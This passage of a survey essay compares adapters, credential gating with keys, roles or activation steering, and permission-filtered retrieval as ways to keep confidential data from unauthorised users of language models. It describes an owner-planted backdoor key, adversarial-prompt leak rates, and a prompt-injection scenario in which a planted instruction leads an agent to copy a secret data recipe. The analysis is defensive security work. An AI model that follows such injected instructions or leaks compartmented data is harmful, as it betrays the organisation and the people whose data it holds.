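Separate adapters cannot learn from each other's data. *DOMBA*, which proposes a different way to train on restricted data, argues that a separate model for each access level may be of little use because each has too little training data. The same concern applies to adapters.

Jayaraman and colleagues' results on SimpleQA seem to confirm it. On new questions, the separate Llama adapters gave the exact answer 2% of the time, while one adapter trained on all ten topics did so 17% of the time. Each separate adapter was trained on only about a tenth of an already small dataset. On the Reuters news, the separate adapters scored 18% and the single adapter 17%. On WMDP, the separate adapters scored 49% and the single adapter 60%.

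For secrets, accuracy on new questions may matter less than accuracy on the training questions. SimpleQA's questions are mostly about unrelated facts, so there is little reason to expect training on some of them to supply the answers to others. Users of a compartment mainly want the model to recall what is in it, and on the training questions the separate adapters did slightly better than the shared one, at 55% against 52%. But 55% is not very good for questions that each adapter had seen five times in training, even allowing for correct answers that were worded differently. An engineer who asked such a model for the exact proportions in a data recipe would still have to check the answer against the source.

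A different problem arises when permissions are finer than compartments. *Permit* argues that separate adapters become hard to maintain as the number of roles and permission levels grows, and that they are poorly suited to hierarchical permissions. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their own approach, which does not support deep hierarchies of compartments with arbitrary overlaps and which they found hard to scale beyond a handful of compartments.

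An organisation can avoid the hierarchy problem by training several adapters on different versions of the same data. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains one adapter on the raw text and others on versions with the sensitive details masked or obscured by statistical noise, then loads one adapter for each request. This works for two or three levels of detail, but each new level requires another edited dataset and another training run.

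### IBM's framework

Companies can already try the approach with open-source software. *Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes an IBM framework that trains an adapter for each part of a business, such as finance, HR, product and engineering. The framework plugs into llm-d, an open-source system for running language models on large clusters of machines. llm-d's founders include IBM Research, Google Cloud, Red Hat and NVIDIA. In March 2026 it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source infrastructure, as an early-stage project.

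The check happens at a gateway in front of the model. In Venkatesh and colleagues' example, an engineer asks for database code for the company's customer service platform. The gateway verifies the request's signed token, which gives the engineer's role, department and clearance. A policy engine, a separate program that applies written access rules, confirms that the engineer may use the engineering adapter. Another component compares the question with the available adapters and selects engineering as the best fit. The gateway then sends the request to a server with that adapter loaded, and the answer includes snippets of the company's own code. A contractor who asks the same question gets general programming advice from the base model.

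Venkatesh and colleagues present this as an alternative to isolated models for each department, which they criticise as expensive and as giving users access to everything or nothing. Their own system has a version of the second problem. They want a partner who asks about the product roadmap to get the release dates, a contractor to get the deadline for one feature, and an executive to get the whole plan with its risks. But an adapter trained on the roadmap gives a user access to all of it or none of it, so the company would need a separate adapter for each audience.

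In a demonstration on IBM Developer, a user called Alice can use adapters for two of IBM's computer lines, while Charlie can use one for its storage systems. The demonstration shows that the routing works, but it reports no measurements of leakage or answer quality. The adapters were trained on IBM Redbooks, technical manuals that anyone can download, and the base model may have been trained on them too. A good answer to Charlie about the computers Alice's adapters cover would therefore not prove a leak, and a bad answer would not prove much about how well the setup would protect real secrets.

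The framework is a sign that engineers find the design practical, but it is weak evidence of how many organisations rely on it. Its examples are ordinary corporate departments. Fleshman and Van Durme mostly discuss hospitals and law firms, and Jayaraman and colleagues discuss clinics and government agencies. None of these sources describes an AI developer using adapters to protect its own research methods.

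### What the proof assumes

Jayaraman and colleagues give a short proof that their design produces only relevant responses. During training, the system sends each compartment's data only to that compartment's adapter, so no other compartment affects those weights. When a user asks a question, the system looks up S_u and activates only the matching adapters. The answer therefore comes from the base model and the user's own compartments, which is the definition of a relevant response. The proof mostly restates the design and is mainly useful for making the assumptions easy to find.

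This view assumes that the system has a correct, tamper-proof record of which compartments each user may read. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could tamper with this record would gain access to any compartment. The same is true of a file server, and organisations know how to manage the risk for people. Agents make it harder to manage because they often run with the credentials of whoever started them. If the head of research starts a code-repair agent from a personal account and the system does not give the agent its own identity, the agent gets access to all four compartments.

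The proof also assumes correct routing, and the phrase "never loaded" is a little too simple. To use hardware efficiently, a server usually holds many adapters in memory and processes several users' requests at the same time. The data recipe's adapter may well be loaded while the code-repair agent's request runs, so the software must avoid applying it to that request. Servers also keep intermediate results from earlier prompts to avoid recomputing them. If the server computed some of these with the recipe's adapter and reused them for the agent, information about the recipe could influence the agent's answer even though the permission check had worked.

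*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) uses protected hardware to run one owner's adapter privately, but leaves this problem to future work. It proposes alternating between different owners' adapters on one base model and checking that requests, memory and outputs stay matched to the right adapter.

Ordinary software bugs are a more familiar risk. In December 2025, the developers of Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for building Llama apps, fixed a router that checked permissions on the normal path through its code but not on a fallback path. Venkatesh and colleagues claim that unauthorised users cannot reach restricted adapters "under any circumstances", which is true only if the gateway has no such path and nobody can reach the model server without going through the gateway. Still, this kind of bug is easier to find and fix than a weakness to jailbreaks,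 because a programmer can read the code, write a test for the missing check and be confident that the bug is fixed.

Even with perfect routing, the definition covers only which weights produce an answer, not which facts the answer contains. The code-repair agent has no clearance for the architecture, but it can still learn the network's layers from the inference-code adapter, and such an answer counts as relevant. The adapters work as intended, but the company divided its compartments so that information about the architecture falls in both.

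The last assumption is that the base model does not already contain the secret. Jayaraman and colleagues say that three of their datasets are newer than the base models' training data, and that the models initially predicted the old Reuters articles badly, which suggests the models had not been trained on those articles or had forgotten them. A hospital is well placed to meet this condition because it can use a base model from an outside company that has never had access to its patient records.

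An AI developer would naturally use its own best model as the base, but that model may have been trained on the company's code, internal documents or records of its staff at work. Those secrets would then have shaped W, and every user could draw on them whichever adapters the server loaded. The company could start from another developer's open model instead, but its researchers would probably get a weaker assistant. Otherwise it has to keep all four compartments out of the training data for every model it might later use as a base.

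## The view that one model can check credentials itself

Adapters cannot protect secrets that the base model has already learned. Supporters of credential gating leave that knowledge in a single model and train or steer it to answer protected questions for users with permission, and to refuse everyone else or give them a less detailed answer.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which calls its method AAAC, makes the general case for using one model. It argues that knowledge spreads across a network and becomes entangled with general ability, so removing one department's knowledge makes the whole model worse. It also argues that adapters take a lot of resources to train, work poorly when permissions change, and separate knowledge that one model could combine.

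*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that began this line of work, objects to separate models because the owner would have to align and maintain each one. It also rejects filtering finished answers, because a model that doesn't account for permissions may mix public and private knowledge in every answer it drafts. The filter could then leave a user with no answer even when public knowledge would have been enough.

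AAAC asserts the entanglement without testing it. The claim is plausible for a network that has learned everything together, but a developer who trains adapters on a frozen base model never mixes the compartments. The point about changing permissions is only partly right. If the pretraining engineer in the invented company moves to the serving team, the company edits one row of its access table and retrains nothing. It has to retrain when the compartments themselves change, for example if it splits the architecture compartment in two. The complaint about broken-up knowledge is better supported, since Jayaraman and colleagues found that separate adapters did much worse than a shared one on new questions from some datasets.

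### A secret key in the prompt

Liu and colleagues' method, SudoLM, takes its name from the command that gives a Unix user administrator rights. It works as follows:

1. The owner decides which of the model's knowledge is privileged and which is public.
2. A program draws ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary. This meaningless string is the key.
3. For each privileged question, the owner prepares a full answer and a refusal. When the key comes before the question, training marks the answer as preferred. When it doesn't, training marks the refusal as preferred. For public questions the answer is always preferred.
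4. The owner trains the model on these pairs.
5. An authorised user's key goes into the system prompt. When the researchers put it in the user's own message instead, the model took it for foreign text and tried to translate it.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ( β log [f(y⁺|x) / f₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [f(y⁻|x) / f₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the input, including the key if there is one, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. f is the probability the model in training gives a response, and f₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy from before this training. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. The quantity falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training only changes which response is more likely when the key is absent, and nothing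 in the calculation removes knowledge from the weights.

Security researchers would call this a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Attackers usually plant backdoors, whereas here the owner does.

Liu and colleagues tested two scenarios on three open models. The first treated all medical knowledge as privileged. They trained on about 7,300 exchanges from an online medical forum, holding back a fifth for testing, and used 1,000 unrelated questions as the public set. The second scenario is closer to a compartment of secrets. It uses TOFU, a collection of 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors, so no model could have learned the facts elsewhere. They first trained the models to memorise all 200 authors, then made 20 of those authors privileged.

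The paper reports accuracy between 94.8% and 98.1% on the fictitious authors, but only 400 of the 4,400 test queries required a refusal, so a model with no protection would score 90.9%. The error rates below, calculated from the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report, are more informative.

| Model | Medical questions answered without the key | Author questions answered without the key | Author questions wrongly refused |
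|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.8% | 17% | 3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 11% | 5% |

The gap between the scenarios makes sense because a model can easily recognise a medical question, but to protect 20 authors out of 200 it has to learn an arbitrary boundary between very similar questions. An AI developer's compartments probably fall between these two cases in difficulty.

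With the key, the models kept nearly all of the protected knowledge, and their general abilities hardly changed. Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys of various lengths, and the models refused every privileged question. This is hard to reconcile with the 17%, because it implies that a wrong key gave better protection than no key. Jailbreaks, which need no key, are a greater danger than guessing, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible keys. The paper does not test jailbreaks.

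SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access. The invented company would need at least four keys, and Liu and colleagues leave multiple keys to future work. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and the company would have to retrain the model to change it.

K-OTG, a 2025 method, puts part of the access control outside the model's learned behaviour. It scrambles the model's hidden states (its intermediate calculations) unless the query comes with the right key.

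### Roles instead of keys

Organisations usually grant permissions by job. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) uses two invented organisations with 20 roles each, from the chief executive down. Superiors inherit their subordinates' permissions. Software places the user's role before every question, and the user cannot edit the role.

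Almheiri and colleagues trained a single adapter for the whole organisation on each of six open models. They used two datasets, one of general questions that a program had sorted into clusters and assigned to roles, and one of workplace questions that a language model had written for each role. Each question produced four training examples. The lowest-ranking role with permission and its immediate superior received the answer, while a role without permission and a role that didn't exist received refusals.

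The models wrongly answered 24% to 50% of the questions they should have refused, and wrongly refused 5% to 23% of those they should have answered. When the same models only had to output "permit" or "deny", they still wrongly permitted 20% to 34%. The models that wrote full answers made more wrongful disclosures on the workplace questions than on the clustered ones, so the artificial boundaries of the clustered questions probably don't explain the errors.

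The average also obscures how much less often the models that wrote full answers refused colleagues than outsiders. On the clustered questions, they refused at least 97% of requests from roles outside the organisation, but only 66% to 76% of requests from colleagues who lacked permission. On the workplace questions, the rate for these colleagues fell to between 50% and 70%. This matters for need-to-know because an ordinary login already stops outsiders, so a compartment is mainly needed to keep out colleagues.

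In a separate test with adversarial prompts, a small Llama model made the right permit-or-deny decision about 70% of the time. Training on examples of such prompts raised this to 87%.

Almheiri and colleagues did not study how to add or change roles after training, and they note that without a way to do so, their method might require retraining the adapter. The argument about changing permissions therefore counts against this method at least as much as against separate adapters. They also concede that a separate adapter for each department might leak less.

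### Permissions written into the prompt

A model that reads its policy at query time can follow a new policy without retraining. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* tests this with databases, where a program can work out the correct decision exactly. It uses Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases, and defines four roles for each database. One role can see everything, and the others only some tables or columns. The model receives the database's structure, the policy, the user's identity and a question. It must write a database query if the user's permissions cover the necessary data and refuse otherwise.

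The study compares three designs: a model that decides from the prompt alone, a pair of models in which one writes the query and the other checks it against the policy, and a model with an adapter trained on permission decisions. It scores them by F1 for refusals, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden requests that were refused, and has a maximum of 1.

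| Design | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt alone, no examples | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| GPT-4o-mini, writer and checker | 0.877 | 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Training gave the best result on the collection it used but transferred poorly to BIRD, whose databases and policies are more complex. On BIRD, the trained Mistral model let through 19% of forbidden requests, and 44% of its refusals were mistaken. Its wrongful permits rose from 8% with short policies to 20% with medium ones and 40% with long ones. These three percentages don't fit well with the recall figures reported beside them, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. Some smaller models also began with a refusal and then wrote part or all of the forbidden query, so counting refusals can miss leaks.

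These experiments test whether a model can apply a rule it has been shown. The weights contained no secret facts, and a real database would enforce its own permissions whatever the model wrote. The results still count against relying on a model to check credentials itself, because applying a written rule is presumably easier than keeping a memorised secret from someone who wants it. The researchers recommend combining a model's awareness of permissions with external checks.

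### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering methods change the model's hidden states while it processes a query. A hidden state is the list of several thousand numbers that represents a token at one layer of the network. AAAC, from January 2026, relies on the observation that the same question produces noticeably different hidden states under different permissions. In preparation, it runs sample questions under each permission and finds the layers where a simple classifier can best tell the permissions apart, which were layers 11 to 13 in Llama-3-8B. It then averages the hidden states for each permission to get a reference point, called an anchor.

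When a user sends a question, the program measures how far the hidden states are from the anchor for that user's permission. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the program replaces each hidden state h in the chosen layers with

h + α(c − h) − β Σ (cⱼ − h)

where c is the anchor for the user's permission and the cⱼ are the anchors for permissions the user lacks. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.02, the hidden state moves more than half of the way towards the user's own anchor and is pushed slightly away from the others. The weights stay the same, so a new permission requires only a new set of labelled examples and an anchor.

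The test used 11,000 artificial questions for five company departments. AAAC reduced the rate of restricted terms in the answers to between 0.5% and 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the policy was only in the prompt. Adversarial prompts succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% with the policy only in the prompt. Responses took 10% to 25% longer.

Even without a policy, however, the rate of restricted terms was only 2.5% to 4.7%. The test used ordinary public models that had never learned any of the departments' secrets, so it shows only that steering can keep an answer within a department's usual subject matter. That is useful, but much less than keeping a known secret. AAAC also lists legitimate overlaps between permissions as a weakness. The invented company has such an overlap because its inference code specifies the architecture.

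*Permit*, from May 2026 and largely the same team, refines the idea. When a permission changes the hidden states, most of the change lies along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 account for 80% of it. Permit therefore learns a matrix R that reduces a hidden state to 32 numbers, z = Rh. For each permission it learns a further small matrix W and a list of numbers b, and then replaces the hidden state with

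h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z)

Rᵀ, the transpose of R, converts the correction back to the original size. W and b together contain only 1,056 numbers per permission, so storing many permissions takes very little space.

Permit can also give partial answers, which a compartment with a single adapter cannot do. In one example, four users ask for the personal details in a patient's record. The first learns only that there was a medical visit, and the second also gets the patient's age, sex and symptoms. The third gets the name, and the fourth gets the address and telephone number too.

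On a set of hospital records, this version of Permit leaked restricted details in 0.0% of answers with Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. When the rules were only in the prompt, the rates were 9.0% and 42.2%. Under adversarial prompts, Llama with Permit leaked details in 1.0% of answers. Llama's answers with Permit were almost as accurate as its answers without any control.

The test had about 300 questions at each permission level, so a level with no observed leaks could still have a true leak rate of up to about 1%. The test also counted an answer as a leak only if it contained text matching a forbidden field. That works for telephone numbers but would miss a research method that the model explained in different words.

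Permit protects records that software puts in the prompt, so the system could remove the forbidden fields before the model sees them. Steering is more useful when a model needs the full record to reason well but should reveal only part of it.

### What the error rates measure

All of these designs still need an ordinary permission check. A model cannot verify who is typing, so other software must log the user in and supply the right key, role or permission. If that software fails, credential gating fails too, and the model's own mistakes add to the risk.

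| Test | Where the protected information was | Wrongful answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, medicine | Weights | 0–0.8% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues, fictitious authors | Weights | 1–17% | 2–5% |
| Almheiri and colleagues, full answers | Partly in the weights | 24–50% | 5–23% |
| *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, trained Mistral | Prompt | 7–19% | 6–44% of refusals were mistaken |
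| AAAC | No real secrets | 0.5–0.9% restricted terms; 8–10% under adversarial prompts | Not reported |
| *Permit*, best version | Prompt | 0–2.5%; 1% under adversarial prompts with Llama | Not reported |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the studies define errors differently. The two steering methods have some of the lowest rates, but they were tested without secrets in the weights. In the only test where the weights certainly contained secret-like facts, two of the three models revealed more than a tenth of the answers. All the trained and steered models were small by current standards. A larger model might follow permissions more reliably, but there is no comparable measurement for a frontier model.

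SudoLM's training included explicit examples of refusal, which is probably why its key worked better than the short tags Jayaraman and colleagues tried with a shared adapter.

The risk from a small error rate also grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt to extract a secret has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one leak. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can limit and monitor them. But an AI agent may send hundreds of queries in a working day, and an attacker who controls the agent can choose queries more likely to succeed than the average test question.

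The absolute standard of Jayaraman and colleagues would require proof that the error rate is zero. Nobody can prove that, because the weights that produce every answer still contain the secret.

### When a low error rate is good enough

Supporters can reply that most confidential information doesn't need absolute protection. Companies already accept that employees sometimes send an email to the wrong person or leave a document in a shared folder. If a colleague occasionally sees a departmental budget, the harm is small, and the usefulness of a model that can adjust its answers to twenty roles may outweigh it.

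This argument is reasonable for information that loses little value if it leaks once and that users have little motive to extract. It does not work for the invented company's data recipe, because a competitor needs to obtain the recipe only once. The company would also have to measure its own error rate with its own data and determined testers, because it cannot get that number from any of the published tests.

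Permit makes a more modest claim, offering no formal guarantee and recommending its method as one layer among several. In the invented company, separate adapters could keep the data recipe away from the code-repair agent, while steering could control how much detail each person with access to the recipe receives. A steering mistake would then affect only people who already had some access to that compartment.

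The choice is harder for secrets that the company's best model has already learned. If the company cannot remove them reliably through unlearning, gating them is better than letting the model answer any casual question about them. But the company should then give access to the model only to people and agents it would trust with those secrets.

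## The view that secrets should stay out of the weights

An organisation that never trains a model on its secrets does not have to remove them from the weights later or teach the model to withhold them. Supporters of retrieval propose leaving the secrets in documents. When someone asks a question, software searches the documents that person may read and adds the relevant passages to the input of an ordinary model, which writes the answer.

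When secret documents stay in a searchable store instead of the weights, permission checks work as they do on a file server, and a change in someone's clearances takes effect at the next search. If the organisation withdraws a document, the next search no longer finds it, and nobody has to retrain the model. An answer can also cite the passage it came from, so a reader can check it. The weights contain nothing from one user's documents for another user to extract.

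Static models on classified networks have mostly worked this way, with users or search tools supplying the documents. German reports that 14,000 teams in 27 US government agencies subscribe to Ask Sage, a platform that uses a customer's own restricted data to answer questions, though the count doesn't show how many use it on secret files. Just Security's *The Law Already Supports AI in Government* argues that retrieval gives agency lawyers a way to approve AI systems that handle sensitive data, including data about Americans.

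### From a document to an answer

Suppose the code-repair agent asks why the company's server runs out of memory on long prompts. A permission-filtered system could handle the question like this:

1. Beforehand, software splits every document into passages of a few paragraphs and gives each passage the label of its compartment.
2. A small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts on similar subjects. A vector database stores the embedding with the passage and its label.
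3. The agent logs in under its own identity, and the system looks up its clearances, which cover only the inference code.
4. The software converts the question into an embedding too. The database finds the closest passages among those labelled "inference code" and ignores the rest.
5. The software checks these passages against the documents' current access lists, in case a permission has changed since it applied the labels.
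6. It places the passages and the question in the model's input, and the model writes the answer.
7. It deletes the input and any intermediate results, or stores them under the same label. German describes systems that erase questions and answers at the end of each session.

### Where the filter must sit

A search engine ranks passages by relevance, so it can return a passage the user isn't allowed to see. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested retrieval on a system shared by several customers and found that, without a permission filter, the system leaked one customer's data to another in 98% to 100% of probes.

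Filtering the finished answer comes too late, because the model has already read the secret and can paraphrase it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from SudoLM's) surveys 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and reports a test of its own. In that test, a filter against copied phrases stopped all verbatim copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who adapted three successive questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

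The surveyed papers also provide some evidence for this view. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38% of the papers that measured whether a model reproduced protected wording, but in only 4% of those that measured whether a system blocked access to documents. The first group contains fewer than 14 papers. Very few of the surveyed papers tested adaptive attackers, so the 4% figure may well be too low.

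An engineer could instead remove forbidden passages from the search results before the model reads them. This hides their text but can still reveal that they exist. Suppose the code-repair agent asks what share of the training data is computer code, and the ten closest passages all belong to the data recipe. The software removes all ten, and the agent can infer from the empty result that the company has plenty of documents on the subject. The agent also misses any useful permitted passage in eleventh place. Searching only the permitted passages from the start avoids both problems.

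*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues that for agents, the filter belongs below the tools. If an agent has 12 tools that each read 10 database tables, a programmer has 120 places to forget the filter, and each omission returns someone else's data without an error message. The paper's stronger design gives the tools' database account access only to filtered views of the data, so a query that tries to bypass the filter fails. This requires changing the production database, which many teams lack the authority to do.

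Keeping permissions and embeddings in the same database also helps, because when they are in separate products, a permission change may take time to reach the search. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, put both in PostgreSQL, a conventional database, and report no such delay and no leakage between customers in a test with 50,000 documents. Searches limited to one customer also took 74% less time than in the usual arrangement. This is a single benchmark of their own design, but the security result is not surprising, because databases have enforced permissions for decades.

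The filter should be ordinary code. *ARBITER* (2025) added AI-driven filtering to role-based permissions and reached 85% accuracy, which the paper describes as not yet good enough to deploy.

### Conditions for correctness

Jayaraman and colleagues extend their definition of access control to retrieval in an appendix. They divide the library C into one collection Cₛ for each compartment s. As before, S_u is the set of compartments that user u may read. An answer is relevant for that user if every passage c that the retriever adds to the question satisfies

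c ∈ C(S_u), where C(S_u) is the union of the collections Cₛ for all s in S_u.

Access control is correct if this holds for every answer to every user. Four conditions together are enough:

- The model is a pretrained one that nobody has fine-tuned on the library.
- The system has a correct record of which compartment each passage belongs to.
- The login system determines S_u, and users cannot change it.
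- The retriever takes passages only from C(S_u).

An auditor can use the same access-advantage test as for adapters, although Jayaraman and colleagues did not run it on a retrieval system.

The definition is a little too broad. A system that searches everything and then deletes the forbidden results satisfies it, even though an empty result reveals something about the forbidden documents. The definition also doesn't cover passages that somebody put in the wrong compartment. As with adapters, an AI developer has a problem if its best model has already learned the secrets.

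A correct filter also does not protect a user with many clearances against a malicious document. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, warns that an attacker can plant instructions in a document with a low classification. If the head of research's agent retrieved such a document from the inference code, the agent might follow an instruction to copy the data recipe into a comment that every serving engineer can read. The filter would have correctly permitted each retrieval. Giving the agent only the clearances its current task needs would limit the damage.

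### What the index still holds

Retrieval keeps secrets out of the model's weights, but the vector database becomes a second copy of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an attacker can reconstruct most of a passage from its embedding, so anyone who can read the database can read the documents. Early releases of several vector databases had no authentication.

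An organisation may not be able to withdraw a document completely at once, because many vector databases only mark a deleted entry as deleted. This takes the entry out of search results immediately but leaves its embedding in the index. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers partly reconstructed texts from these embeddings, with an overlap score of 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the encryption keys reduced the score to zero. The same kind of attack scored only 0.009 on clinical notes with no defence, probably because the attacker's software was bad at medical text, so a low score is not always evidence of protection.

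Withdrawal therefore takes effect immediately against someone who can only ask questions. To protect against someone who can copy the database, the organisation must rebuild the index or destroy the keys, and also delete stored copies of old answers. These are routine jobs, and an administrator can verify that they succeeded.

### Joining separate sources

The main objections to retrieval come from people who build adapters, and are more about usefulness than security. In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues write that retrieval can be poor at combining knowledge from separate sources and may lack the "fluency" of trained knowledge on complex tasks.

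The first complaint has some merit. In the earlier example, a new model handles long documents worse than its predecessor. A search on that question would probably find notes on how the architecture handles long inputs. The actual cause might be a step in the data recipe that removes very large files, described in a line that mentions neither the symptom nor the architecture. If the search misses that line, the model answering the question cannot connect the step to the symptom.

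An agent can reduce the problem by searching several times, using the first passages it finds to choose the next query. Other systems store links between documents and follow them. *Retrieval Pivot*, one of the methods listed in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), checks permissions at every link, because a permitted document can link to a forbidden one. Once both passages are in the model's input, the model can reason about them together.

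Training does not automatically join sources either. In Alabdulkareem and colleagues' experiment on database queries, a model trained on all three databases gave exactly the right answer to at most 1.7% of the questions that spanned them, unless it had also trained on such questions. They concede that for practical work on this task, putting the database descriptions in the prompt is easier and gives the same result. They come close to endorsing retrieval for this example, although a company's whole archive, unlike three short descriptions, would not fit in a prompt.

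### Recall and fluency

None of the adapter papers compares its adapters with retrieval on the same data. Alabdulkareem and colleagues compare ways of combining adapters, and Venkatesh and colleagues report no measurements. Jayaraman and colleagues compare adapters with other kinds of training, but their results do show how well training stores facts. The table gives the share of questions that the separate Llama adapters answered word for word.

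| Dataset | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (multiple choice) | 84% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | 55% | 2% |
| GPQA | 31% | 4% |
| RCV1 | 31% | 18% |

For looking up known facts, the first column matters more. Retrieval can fail at this task if the search misses the passage or the model misreads it. Assuming the model copies a short fact correctly 95% of the time, retrieval would match the SimpleQA adapters if the search found the right passage in 58% of cases. That rate looks easy to reach for short factual questions, but the comparison is calculated rather than measured.

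The adapters might also do better with more training. Full fine-tuning of the same model raised recall to 68% on SimpleQA and 78% on the Reuters news, but recall on WMDP fell to 26%, about what guessing would give. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the drop to full fine-tuning's sensitivity to the training settings.

These results provide little evidence about fluency. A model trained on ten thousand internal reports may pick up the company's vocabulary, its usual reasoning and patterns that no single report contains, while retrieval supplies only the few passages that a search selects. This advantage is plausible, but neither side has measured it on this kind of restricted material.

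### Coarse permissions

Venkatesh and colleagues say that retrieval "doesn't suffice when document-level permissions are too coarse and complex reasoning is required". They give no data for this, and coarse permissions are a bigger problem for their own all-or-nothing adapters. A retrieval system can label each passage separately, so a contractor could get only the paragraph of a product roadmap that gives one feature's deadline. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a move towards even finer filters that check individual names and other details before the text reaches the model.

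Someone still has to supply the labels. US agencies have to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and at what level, but most companies label whole files or folders. Sorting old documents paragraph by paragraph would be slow, and a model that did it automatically would make mistakes. Filtering is also not enough for some answers. If a partner may know roughly when a product will launch but not the exact date, no passage in the roadmap is suitable, and an employee has to write one. An employee would also have to write the training data for a partner's adapter.

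### Facts and skills in the invented company

None of these works tests an AI developer's research secrets, so the following division is inference. The division depends on whether an expert would answer a question by looking it up in a file or from experience.

| Compartment | Can be looked up | May need training |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | Sources, proportions, filter settings | Judging whether a filter removes good text |
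| Architecture | Layer sizes, results of failed designs | Predicting whether a new design will work at a larger scale |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward rules, learning-rate schedule | Noticing early that a model is exploiting a flaw in the rewards |
| Inference code | The code and its documentation | Anticipating which change will slow the server down |

A learning-rate schedule sets how much training changes the weights at each stage of a run. It is a short list of numbers, and one wrong digit can ruin an expensive run, so an engineer should want the model to copy it from the current document. An adapter that was usually right would be worse than useless, because its errors would look just like its correct answers.

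When the error on the training data jumps during a run, the engineer has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier copy of the model, or stop. Retrieval can help by finding written reports on the most similar past failures. But much of an expert's judgement comes from watching hundreds of runs, including uneventful ones that nobody wrote up, and the expert may not be able to say which features of an error curve matter. Training a model on the records of all those runs might capture some of that judgement.

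But a strong general model with five well-chosen past runs in its input might judge as well as an adapter trained on a thousand. The company could test this cheaply by having both systems predict the hidden outcomes of some old runs. If the adapter did clearly better, the company could use it for that judgement and keep the schedules and proportions in documents. The adapter would still need the same protection as the most sensitive run in its training data, since nobody could be sure that it had learned only the skill.

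## Whether adapters can be combined for people with several clearances

Four of the six holders in the invented company have clearances for more than one compartment. The server can find the right adapters for each of them, but it must then produce one answer from adapters trained on separate data. All the methods for doing this use only adapters that the user's clearances allow, so they enforce permissions equally well. They differ widely in how useful their answers are and in how much training and computing they need.

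### One adapter for every set of clearances

The company could avoid combining adapters by training one for each set of clearances. It might need up to 15 adapters for four compartments and 1,023 for ten, the same numbers as for separate models. The data recipe, for example, belongs to eight of the 15 sets, because each of the other three compartments can be either in or out (2 × 2 × 2). With an adapter for every set, the company would therefore train on each compartment's data eight times, or 512 times if there were ten compartments.

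Alabdulkareem and colleagues call this approach impractical for more than four compartments. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer sets of compartments than the maximum. The invented company needs six sets, which together contain 12 compartments' worth of data (4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1). If the compartments are about the same size, this takes three times as much training as one adapter for each of the four compartments.

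This takes little compute by an AI developer's standards. Fleshman and Van Durme report a total of roughly 700 to 900 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to train adapters on just over a million web pages. Three times that is at most 2,700 hours. Adapters for a frontier-sized base model would need much more, but still very little compared with the company's main training runs.

Upkeep is the bigger problem. Four of the six sets include the inference code, which changes constantly, and every significant change means retraining four adapters instead of one. An employee whose clearances form a new set has to wait for a training run. Each extra adapter is also another file a thief could steal.

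### Averaging the adapters

Jayaraman and colleagues compare three ways to serve a user with several clearances.

The first, Activate, switches on all of the user's adapters and averages their effects. With two adapters, a layer computes

h = Wx + ½(B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x)

so each adapter works at half strength. With four, each would work at a quarter. Activate needs no preparation, and a change in someone's clearances takes effect at once.

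The second, Merge, combines the adapters into one file beforehand. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately would not do, because

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

and the last two terms pair one compartment's A with the other's B, a combination that nobody trained. Jayaraman and colleagues tried several more careful methods and chose one based on singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength. *PermDoRA* describes a common version:

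1. Multiply out BA for each adapter.
2. Average the products. The average of two rank-16 products can have a rank of up to 32.
3. Split the average into its directions, keep the 16 strongest and discard the rest.
4. Save the result as a new pair of small matrices, the same size as one of the original adapters.

The third approach, Union, trains a new adapter on the combined data from all the user's compartments. This is the approach that uses up to 15 adapters.

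The table shows the utility gap for exact answers when a user holds two clearances, with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model. The gap compares answers from the right adapters with answers from the wrong ones, so a low figure usually means the right adapters did not help much.

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
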